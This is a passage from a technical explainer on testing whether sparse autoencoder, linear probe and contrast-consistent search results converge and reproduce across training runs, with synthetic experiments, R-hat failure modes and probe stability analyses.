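Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching off random samples of them and comparing the damage with that from switching off stable latents. Unstable latents are active less often, so the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, and repeated each comparison ten times. Switching off the stable latents still reduced explained variance much more, and it did more harm to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

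This is compatible with the finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible, because the two results describe different parts of the distribution. A random sample of unstable latents shows the effect of a typical one, while Delisle and Tan's ranking picks out the extremes. Across all latents, they too found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility (0.11 to 0.19 in every model). Most unstable latents can therefore have little effect even if a few dozen have a very large one, and a random sample will usually contain few of those.

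Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Substrings appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone, with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100.

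Spelling information plausibly lies in a divided subspace. There are thousands of word fragments, and if the language model represents them in fewer dimensions than there are fragments, an SAE can group them in many ways. This explanation is a guess, but a synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that such crowding is enough to produce unstable latents.

The synthetic data had 32 dimensions and was built from 100 true features. Eighty pointed in unrestricted random directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly, and those latents reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike than expected by chance. Three directions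 spread around a plane can reconstruct any vector in it with positive activations, so training for reconstruction alone does little to steer an SAE toward the original 20. The pattern held for other subspace sizes and numbers of active features.

The individual features could still be partly recovered from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. Each remainder should be close to a single true feature from the plane. Grouping the remainders into 20 clusters and using the cluster centres as decoder directions brought the dictionary noticeably closer to the true features. The method requires the number of features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model, and retraining the encoder afterwards did not improve reconstruction.

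Gerasimov and colleagues trained control SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly, so a high score doesn't show that a latent would reappear in a second run. They don't claim that all unstable latents in a trained language model come from divided subspaces, and it is still unknown how many do.

### From pattern to next test

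A failed run will disagree with every other run, so it helps to check that all runs reached about the same held-out loss before looking for a cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One run has a clearly higher loss and low agreement with all others | Failed training | Retrain it with another seed before comparing |
| The loss is flat but agreement is near the random baseline | Too little training | Train new sets of runs three and ten times as long |
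| Agreement still rises with each longer budget | Too little training | Continue until a doubling adds less than the chosen tolerance |
| Agreement spikes early and then falls | Resampling of dead latents | Repeat without resampling and compare the final levels |
| Mostly rare latents disagree | Too few examples, or too few latents | Train for longer; if that fails, use a wider dictionary |
| Agreement levels off below 1 and losses are equal | Several equally good solutions | Add a small activation penalty and see whether agreement rises at the same loss and sparsity |
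| The most important latents disagree more than the rest | Different ways of rebuilding one dominant direction | Measure each latent's alignment with the first principal component |
| Latents differ but their span agrees well above chance | A shared subspace divided differently | Switch off the unmatched latents as a group and measure the damage |
| Neither latents nor their span agree after long training | Different features in each run | Train more runs and count how many new latents each one adds |

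## Why runs can agree and still be wrong

If runs disagree, some of what they learned depends on chance. Agreement is harder to interpret, because all the runs can be wrong in the same way. R-hat compares chains only with one another, never with the target distribution, so every version of it can miss five kinds of error:

- None of the chains has visited some important region.
- The monitored quantity looks the same whether or not the fault is present.
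- The chains started too close together and have not had time to separate.
- The chains agree for a while and then separate again.
- All the chains share an error, such as the bias of an inexact sampler.

SAE runs can go wrong in all of these ways too.

### A region that no run has visited

Suppose 90% of a target distribution's probability lies in a bell curve around 0 and 10% in a bell curve around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the overall mean is 1. Four chains that start near 0 will almost certainly stay there for thousands of draws. With 400 effective draws in total, their estimate of the mean is 0 with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it 20 standard errors below the true mean. Their draws also include no values above 5, although such values have a probability of 10%.

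The classic, rank-normalised, folded and local versions of R-hat are all close to 1, and so is R*, because all four chains sample the same distribution. That distribution is only part of the target. The result depends on where the chains start. If one chain had started near 10, the chain means would have been 0, 0, 0 and 10, giving a B of 25 and an R-hat of about 5.1.

Rare features are the closest SAE counterpart of the smaller peak. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built synthetic data from 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each sample. The most common were active in one sample out of 16, and the rarest in about three out of a million. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Three of the four types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several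 sizes together) had the low recovery mentioned earlier, at most 9% of the true features with 71% of the variance explained. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 43%.

Differences in how often features activate help explain why reconstruction can be so much better than recovery. The most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without giving the other features their own latents. More seeds are unlikely to help, because the reconstruction loss favours common features in every run. The latents for common features may agree very well across runs, but comparing runs can't reveal a feature that all of them left out.

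### No fast diagnostic works for every chain

A better diagnostic would not remove the problem entirely. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* that testing convergence is computationally hard in general, whatever diagnostic is used.

They measure how far a chain is from its target by the variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. They make the diagnostic's task as easy as they can. R-hat receives only the draws, but this diagnostic receives the complete rule by which the chain moves, its starting point, and a correct upper limit t_max on the number of steps the chain needs to converge.

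The diagnostic must accept a chain that comes within a distance of 1/4 − δ of the target in fewer than t steps, and reject one that is still more than 1/4 + δ away after ct steps. For chains in between, either answer will do. Even so, the task is hard whenever

c < t_max/(4t) × ln(2/(1 + 4δ))

If δ is 1/8, t is 1,000 steps and t_max is a million, the limit on c is about 72. The hard task is then to tell a chain within 1/8 of its target by step 1,000 from one still more than 3/8 away at step 71,000. These numbers only illustrate the size of the gap, since the theorem is about how the computation grows as chains become more complex.

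"Hard" here means that a fast solution could be used to quickly solve every problem in a class called SZK (statistical zero knowledge). One such problem is deciding whether two programs with random outputs have similar or very different output distributions. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all SZK problems in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). If the diagnostic has to consider every possible starting point, the task is coNP-hard, which is even stronger evidence against a fast solution. If the convergence time may be exponentially long, the task is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any coNP problem.

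These are worst-case results, so a diagnostic can still be reliable for a particular family of models. They also do not apply directly to SAE training, which has no target distribution. But unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, no refinement of R-hat can certify convergence for every chain.

### Monitoring a quantity that misses the fault

Suppose four chains sample the earlier target with two equal peaks at −5 and 5, and two chains are stuck on each peak. R-hat is about 5.9 for the position but 1 for the log-density, because both peaks have the same height and shape. People often monitor the log-density when a model has too many parameters to monitor separately.

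Standard SAE benchmarks can be just as insensitive. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random baselines on Gemma 2 2B, and these scored about as well as fully trained SAEs. One kind had a random decoder that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third kind, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder could change, but every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

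Even in reconstruction, the baselines came close, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. A dictionary with 73,728 latents may contain a useful latent for many properties even if its directions are random.

Decoder similarity is more informative, but it ignores the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether latents with the right direction also respond to the right feature. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 synthetic features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, with four latents active at a time in a good SAE and 13 in a deliberately poor one.

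A feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder direction was at least 0.90. Bal presented 500 inputs containing only that feature and recorded how often the matched latent was active.

| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent was never active | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity of these matches | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986 to 0.9995 |

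Two of the most exact matches in the good SAE were useless for detecting their features, because the network had stored some pairs of features along a single axis, pointing in opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The SAE learned one latent for this axis, and because its encoder passes only positive values, the latent was active on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8. The recovery score uses absolute cosines, so both features counted as recovered. Better training would not fix this, because it would only align the latent more exactly with the shared axis.

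Absolute cosines could mislead a comparison between runs in the same way. If a latent in one run responds to feature 1 and its partner in another run responds to feature 8, Song and colleagues' pairwise dictionary correlation would score them as a perfect match, even though the two latents are never active on the same input.

Bal also switched off the shared latent when feature 1 was present, which changed that feature's output 535 times as much as the average change in the other outputs. When feature 8 was present, switching off the latent changed nothing because it was already inactive. But forcing it to a negative value increased feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The latent can therefore be used to steer feature 8 but not to detect it.

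The abstract also gives a misleading rate of 77% for the poor SAE. This rate comes from an earlier version of the experiment and counts inactive latents among the best matches for all 22 features, although most of those features fell short of the 0.90 threshold. The later figures in the table count only features that passed it. They come from one training run per SAE, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

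A small test on a published SAE for GPT-2 found one similar case. Of 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, seven had a matching latent at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active on the prompts about its concept. Here each concept direction was estimated from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the mismatch.

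### Starting points that are too close together

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen SAEs after noticing that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off early, while the decoder directions are still close to their random starting values. They suggest that training may be "lazy", with most of the improvement coming from small adjustments to many directions. Consistent with this, soft-frozen SAEs explained only about 6% less of the variance than unrestricted ones.

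Lazy training makes shared starting weights especially misleading in a convergence check. Suppose two runs start with the same decoder, and every direction ends with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value. If the changes in the two runs are unrelated, matched directions will have a cosine similarity of about 0.8² = 0.64. With frozen decoders, it would be exactly 1. Unrelated dictionaries of this size would have a matched similarity of only about 0.1 if their directions were spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions, so 0.64 would look like strong agreement even though it comes entirely from the random starting values.

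Using independent starting weights exposes the problem, because lazy runs, which move little from their starting weights, then stay far apart. When runs must share starting weights, for example to isolate the effect of data order, it helps to report how similar each trained dictionary is to its starting weights. If two runs are no more similar than their distances from the start would predict, their agreement is not evidence that they learned the same features.

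### Agreement that does not last

Checking R-hat repeatedly makes it more likely to pass by chance. If unconverged chains have a 5% chance of passing any one check, and the checks are far enough apart to be independent, the chains have a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20. A rule that stops at the first pass is therefore more likely to stop too early than a rule that checks only once.

In SAE training, agreement can also rise for reasons other than chance. It briefly spiked to 0.888 after Liu resampled dead latents, and a rule that stopped training once agreement passed 0.8 would have accepted those SAEs at the spike. The same rule would never have accepted the runs without resampling, even though they ended with higher agreement.

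The spike may occur because resampling gives new latents similar directions in every run. Some resampling methods point new latents at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and those may be the same inputs in different runs. Further training would then make the directions diverge again. Whatever the cause, a single high score is weak evidence. It is safer to require agreement over several widely spaced checks, all well after the last resampling.

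### An error that every run shares

Some errors come from the training objective, so all runs share them even if each run finds the best possible solution. Suppose the true features are one for dogs, pointing along (1, 0), and one for poodles, pointing along (0, 1), and the poodle feature is active only when the dog feature is. If each feature has activation 1 when active, every nonzero input is either (1, 0) or (1, 1).

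| Dictionary | Total activation for (1, 0) | Total activation for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True directions: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Merged directions: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can reconstruct both inputs exactly, but the merged one does so with less total activation, so an L1 penalty favours it. Runs that all learn the merged dictionary will agree perfectly in directions, activations and function, even though none of them has a separate latent for the poodle feature. The closest latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that feature.

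Lionel Levine's research agenda MAIS contains a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has this merged form. It also proposes an experiment to find out when trained SAEs recover the true features and when they merge them. Alexis Plascencia carried out part of this experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* and found that the SAEs neither recovered the true features nor merged them.

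The data had 64 dimensions and 256 true features with random directions. Active features had a strength between 1 and 2. Each feature was active in one sample out of 32, except for nested features, which were rarer because their parent feature also had to be active. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on about 262,000 samples, using the whole dataset for each of 200,000 updates. The experiment covered ten combinations of penalty, dictionary size and share of nested features, with 20 random starts for each. A dictionary counted as recovered only if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

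None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a latent that met the merge criterion. Only 215 of 51,200 possible feature matches (0.4%) passed the 0.95 threshold. The following averages are for data in which half of the feature pairs were nested. About six true features were active in each sample.

| L1 penalty | Latents | Median cosine of the best match | True features with a match above 0.90 | Active latents per sample |
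|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 120 |

Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with a squared error of at most about a thousandth of the inputs' average squared length. This may be because the SAEs used more active latents than the data had dimensions (last column), although many of the activations were tiny. With that many directions available, the SAEs could rebuild an input without finding the features behind it.

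The final losses of the 20 runs in each setting agreed to three decimal places. This agreement means little at the smallest penalty, where the whole loss is probably only about 0.001, but Plascencia also plots the range of loss curves for the setting with 512 latents, and it is very narrow. Anyone who judged these losses against a practical tolerance would correctly conclude that the runs had converged to the same quality of solution, even though the solution was wrong in every run.

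Longer training barely improved alignment. Plascencia continued the 20 runs that used a penalty of 0.003, the best-aligned setting, for another 200,000 updates. The median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features with a match above 0.90 stayed at about 23. Switching to random batches didn't help either, and the median stayed flat for the last 140,000 of 200,000 steps.

The random batches made training 64 times faster, so Plascencia used them to cover all 165 combinations in the proposed experiment, with 20 runs each. None of these 3,300 runs recovered the dictionary either. A third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so, but even in the best setting only 4.6% of the true features had a match on average.

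Plascencia compares each dictionary with the true features but not with the dictionaries from other seeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether runs with similar losses also learned similar latents. Latents that far from the true features might well differ between runs. If they did, matching them across runs would have revealed a problem that was not visible in the losses. The experiment also used only one random draw of the true dictionary, and all the SAEs used a ReLU with an L1 penalty.

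Changing the type of SAE can expose an error that changing the seed cannot. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 of their true features equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered three, where a match required a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Comparing reconstruction across BatchTopK runs alone could not have shown that a far better dictionary existed.

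### How well agreement tracks the truth

Agreement is still informative despite these failures. Choi and colleagues found that decoder agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and that agreement in the activations of matched latents correlated at 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. Their synthetic data had 3,072 to 12,288 true features in 768 dimensions, with feature frequencies ranging from equal to very unequal. Based on these results, Choi and colleagues propose agreement between seeds as a complementary measure for real models, where the true features are unknown.

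Geometry explains most of this relationship. Suppose that in each of two runs, a latent has a cosine similarity of c with the true feature, and that the errors in the two runs are unrelated. Unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the two latents have a cosine similarity of about c². TopK SAEs on data with 6,144 equally common features fit this well. Their average recovery was 0.81, which predicts an agreement of 0.66, and the measured agreement was 0.67.

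Low agreement between runs is evidence that at least one of them failed to recover the true features. If two matched latents have a cosine similarity of 0.3, they are about 73 degrees apart, so at least one must be 36 degrees or more from any given true feature. High agreement doesn't show that either run succeeded, because matched latents can be close to each other and both far from any true feature.

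The calculation can also reveal shared errors on synthetic data. For values between 0 and 1, c² is never larger than c, so if the runs' errors are unrelated, average agreement should not exceed average recovery, except slightly through chance matches. Agreement far above recovery suggests that the runs are making the same mistakes. MP-SAE showed this pattern when some of the 6,144 features were much more common than others.

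| | TopK | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder agreement between seeds | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Recovery of true directions | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Activation agreement between seeds | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Recovery of true activations | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Explained variance | 0.55 | 0.19 |

MP-SAE looks slightly better than TopK on decoder agreement alone, although its directions are far from the true ones. Near-duplicate latents may partly explain its agreement score, since the MP-SAE dictionaries contained almost 1,500 of them. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues removed near-duplicates from dictionaries for the image model CLIP, and agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

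One such method can greatly weaken the correlation between decoder agreement and recovery within a setting. For the six existing types of SAE on the data in the table, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.2, compared with 0.93 when MP-SAE is excluded. The overall correlation of 0.90 is also partly due to pooling easy and hard settings, because easy data raises both agreement and recovery. Someone who studies a single language model has only one setting and can't tell from decoder agreement alone whether a method is an exception.

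Activation agreement and explained variance both exposed the problem with MP-SAE, but even a correlation of 0.99 does not make activation agreement sufficient to establish recovery. Choi and colleagues generated their features independently, so their data excluded nested features, where one feature is active only when another is. Nested features can make every run converge on the same merged dictionary. Choi and colleagues also state that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

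### What known truth and interventions add

Synthetic data with known features lets a researcher check whether runs that agree are also correct, by comparing every latent with the true features. The result holds only for similar data, however. In experiments by Choi and colleagues with equally common features, the recovery score of TopK SAEs fell from 0.98 with 3,072 true features to 0.18 with 12,288. Nobody knows which of these conditions is closest to a real language model. If a method fails on easy synthetic data, there is little reason to trust it on a real model, but passing that test doesn't guarantee that it will work on harder data.

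A useful synthetic test therefore includes the difficulties that may cause shared errors, such as rare features, nested features and features that point in opposite directions, and varies each one separately. In Plascencia's data, nested features were also much rarer than the others, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

Negative controls estimate how much runs would agree if the activations contained nothing to discover. Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes SAEs with random decoders, as well as artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real ones. If SAEs trained on the artificial activations agree as well as those trained on real ones, their agreement may reflect only the overall shape of the data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation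 of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* combines random baselines with checks on when latents are active, causal tests and synthetic data.

Interventions work on the real model and test what people want to use a latent for. Bal recommends a sequence of checks that starts with the cheapest:

1. Compare the decoder direction with a known or estimated feature direction.
2. Measure how often the latent is active when the feature is present.
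3. Switch the latent off and compare the effect on the feature with the effect on everything else.
4. Force the latent on, with the correct sign, and make the same comparison.

Measuring activity takes only one pass through the encoder and would have identified all the inactive latents in Bal's experiment. The two interventions test a latent for different uses. Monitoring a model for a feature requires the latent to be active when the feature is present, while steering requires the forced activation to have the right effect. The latent shared by features 1 and 8 passed the steering test for feature 8 but failed the monitoring test. In a multi-run comparison, it makes sense to repeat the relevant test on the matched latent in every run, because latents with similar directions may still respond to different inputs.

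Interventions also need a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did as well as fully trained ones on causal editing, so a successful edit can show that a latent is useful for changing an attribute without showing that training discovered a feature of the model. Interventions also test only existing latents, so they cannot reveal a feature that every run missed. With synthetic data, a researcher can count the missing features directly.

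## Checking probes and transcoders

Linear probes are easier to check than SAEs because each probe has only one direction, so no matching between runs is needed, and the usual training objective has a single optimum. Transcoders are harder to check because two latents count as the same only if both their encoder and decoder directions match.

### Linear probes with a penalty

Many researchers train logistic probes with a penalty on the squared weights:

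loss = average cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The cross-entropy is convex (it never curves downwards), and the penalty adds a curvature of λ in every direction, so the loss has exactly one lowest point. If two runs on the same data end with different weights, at least one stopped too early.

The gradient reveals this without a second run. Because the curvature is at least λ everywhere, the gradient grows by at least λ per unit of distance from the optimum, so

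distance from the optimum ≤ (length of the gradient) / λ

This holds exactly if the probe has no constant term b or if the penalty covers b too. Suppose λ is 0.01, the weights have length 2 and the gradient has length 0.0001. The weights are then within 0.01 of the optimum, and any two runs that pass this check have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. With λ = 0.0001, the same gradient only guarantees that the weights are within 1 of the optimum, which is half their length.

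The value of λ depends on how the software defines the penalty. In scikit-learn, a common Python library, users set C instead, and λ = 1/(Cn) for n examples. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses C = 1, which for 1,000 examples would mean λ = 0.001. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives a regularisation strength of 10 for its deception probe. Readers need to know whether the loss is a sum or an average before they can use that figure in the formula.

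Changing the seed may also have no effect. Scikit-learn's LBFGS solver, which the 2025 paper uses, starts with all weights at zero and uses every example in each step, so a second fit with another seed gives the same weights and provides no information about convergence.

### Linear probes without a penalty

Data are linearly separable if some w gives every "yes" example a positive score and every "no" example a negative one. Data with more dimensions than examples are almost always separable, even with random labels. The cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss.

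Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its direction leaves the widest gap between the two classes, so it is called the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm appears because an example with a score of m on the correct side contributes about e^(−m) to the gradient. Raising the score by one unit therefore multiplies the number of steps needed by about 2.7.

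All runs approach the same direction, but extremely slowly. Suppose ŵ has length 1, and the remainders of two runs have length 3 and are perpendicular to ŵ and to each other. The cosine similarity between the runs is then (log t)² / ((log t)² + 9), while the training loss falls roughly as 1/t.

| Steps | Order of the training loss | Cosine similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
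| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.95 |
| 100 million | 0.00000001 | 0.97 |

Reaching 0.99 would take about 10 trillion steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that with a fixed learning rate, no loss in a broad family gives faster convergence than 1/log t.

R-hat on the weights would not help here. The component along ŵ grows by log 2 over the second half of each run, however long the run is, so split R-hat for that component stays at about 2.2 even after the first half is discarded. It makes more sense to monitor the cosine similarity between runs, or to compute ŵ directly with a support vector machine, which finds the maximum-margin direction. Adding a penalty also solves the problem, and the direction of the optimum approaches ŵ as the penalty approaches zero.

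The validation loss can mislead too. If ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in an image classifier, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

These results apply to gradient descent, with or without momentum. Adam, which scales each weight's steps separately, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after 2 million epochs in the experiment. Two unpenalised probes trained with different optimisers may therefore learn different directions.

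### Weights that the data never change

A least-squares probe predicts a numerical label y with the score w·x. Its loss and gradient are

loss = Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

gradient = 2 Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The gradient is a sum of multiples of the training activations xᵢ, so each step changes the weights only within the span of those activations. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the span has at most 1,000 dimensions, and the weights keep their starting values in the other 3,096 or more.

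A case with two dimensions and one example, (1, 0) with a label of 1, shows the effect. A run that starts at (0, 3) ends at (1, 3), and a run that starts at (0, −3) ends at (1, −3). Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but their cosine similarity is −0.8. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that gradient descent and SGD both end at the solution closest to the starting point.

How much this matters depends on the size of the starting weights. By default, PyTorch draws each weight of a linear layer uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For d = 4,096, the squared length of the frozen part is then about 0.25. However long they train, two runs will have a cosine similarity of about 0.80 if the learned part has a length of 1, and about 0.26 if it has a length of 0.3.

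The runs agree on the training data but can differ on new data. If a new activation has a component of length 10 outside the span of the training activations, the two predictions will typically differ by about 0.13. For comparison, the labels might be −1 and 1.

Starting every run at zero removes the disagreement because all the runs then reach the solution with the smallest weights, as *Fit without fear* (2021) shows. This solution is a sensible choice because it ignores directions that never occurred in training. But the agreement is not evidence that the data determined the other 3,096 components.

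A penalty removes the frozen part, but it may take a long time. Each step multiplies that part by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate. If γ and λ are both 0.01, 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. The gradient check detects the remainder because the penalty adds λ times that remainder to the gradient.

Logistic probes have the same frozen part because their gradients also lie in the span of the data. In the separable case, this part contributes to the slowly fading remainder ρ(t).

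### Sampling error in the labelled data

A probe's direction can depend heavily on the choice of labelled examples, even when training reaches the exact optimum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, such as variation between datasets, from non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well. The frozen weights are a case of non-identifiability, which a penalty can resolve. Estimation error remains even when the optimum is unique, and measuring it requires training on different samples. For a penalised linear probe, one well-converged fit per sample is enough.

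*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses the bootstrap to check whether its probe directions are stable. Each probe has 2,048 dimensions but only 64 training examples, in 32 pairs. The procedure draws 32 pairs at random with replacement, retrains the probe, and computes the cosine similarity between the new direction and the one from the full data. It repeats this 200 times and counts the direction as stable if the average similarity is above 0.8.

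That threshold may be too low, because each bootstrap sample is drawn from the full set. Suppose the labels are random and different pairs are nearly perpendicular, as unrelated vectors are in 2,048 dimensions. The maximum-margin direction is then roughly the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label. A bootstrap sample contains about 64% of the distinct pairs, so its direction has a cosine similarity of about √0.64 = 0.80 with the full-data direction. A probe trained on random labels could therefore come close to the threshold. Training two probes on separate halves of the data avoids this, because their similarity would be near zero if the labels were random.

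Overlap between training sets also affects the results in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026). Mehrafarin and Konstas trained penalised probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce the correct answer when copied into a run that answers directly. They divided the questions into five parts and trained each probe on four of them. The least similar weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, but any two training sets shared three quarters of their questions.

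If sampling noise behaves as it does for an average, this overlap raises a cosine of c between separate samples to c + 0.75(1 − c). The worst pair's cosine of 0.82 then corresponds to a c of only about 0.28, though this estimate is rough because logistic probes need not behave like averages. The difference between the class means, another common way to choose a direction, was much more stable, with a cosine of 0.99, which corresponds to a c of about 0.96.

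In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different subsets of 500 examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The paper attributes part of this to different local minima, but a linear logistic probe has none, so sampling error and leftover influence from the starting weights are more likely causes. If the ten directions share a common component and their errors are unrelated, each has a cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with that component. Their average would have a cosine of about 0.88 with it, so averaging can recover a direction that no single probe estimates well.

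Resampling should keep related examples together. Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question because hidden states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Splitting by token would put near-copies in both samples and make the probe look more stable than it is.

### Comparing scores instead of weights

Two probes can have different weights and still give almost the same scores. Suppose one input has a variance of 100 and another, unrelated to the first, has a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second input hardly varies. A covariance-weighted cosine measures this correlation directly:

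weighted cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

The weighting made a large difference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), where the activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably in fewer than 100. The weighted cosine similarity between probes explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe for one kind of truth worked on another, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

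The covariance should come from held-out data. On the training data, the frozen parts of two least-squares probes don't affect the scores, so the weighted cosine would be 1 however much those parts differ. Agreement in scores is also not enough for steering a model by adding w to its activations, because this adds every component of w, including those that don't affect the scores.

A probe that combines several directions can also divide the same information among them differently from one fit to the next. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) refitted a detector of AI-generated images five times. The overall decision boundary was reproducible, but the eight axes of a factorised version were not, even after they were matched between refits.

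### Multilayer probes

A probe with a hidden layer can have several optima. With a single ReLU hidden unit, it can get stuck in the same way as the one-latent SAE that learned either u or −u. Suppose a quarter of the activations lie near u, a quarter near −u and half near zero, and the correct label is "yes" near both u and −u. One run may produce a probe that predicts "yes" only near u, and another run a probe that predicts "yes" only near −u. Both probes are 75% accurate, but they disagree on half of the inputs.

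Hidden units, like SAE latents, also have no fixed order. If only the predictions matter, comparing predictions on held-out activations is simpler than comparing weights. A small gradient no longer guarantees that runs agree, because the gradient is zero at every optimum. The check requires several runs from scattered starting points, as well as resampled training data.

### Contrast-consistent search

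Some probes have several optima because they use no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out whether a language model internally represents statements as true or false. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

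(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the useless solution in which both are 0.5.

The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true". Negating w and b turns every p into 1 − p. For a consistent pair, this swaps p⁺ and p⁻ and leaves the loss unchanged. Two restarts can therefore converge to the same line but have a cosine similarity of −1, with accuracies of 90% and 10%. Before comparing restarts, one has to flip signs so that their directions agree as well as possible. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies.

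They also ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This improves the final probe but hides how much the restarts varied. A convergence check should repeat the whole procedure, including the selection, and compare the selected probes.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) trained CCS probes from 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. The table gives accuracies for six of them, with activations taken at the answer token.

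| Dataset | Lowest | Median | Highest | Closed-form solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities (statements about locations) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| amazon (product reviews) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| imdb (film reviews) | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| snli (inference between sentences) | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| copa (causes and effects) | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| rte (inference between texts) | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% |

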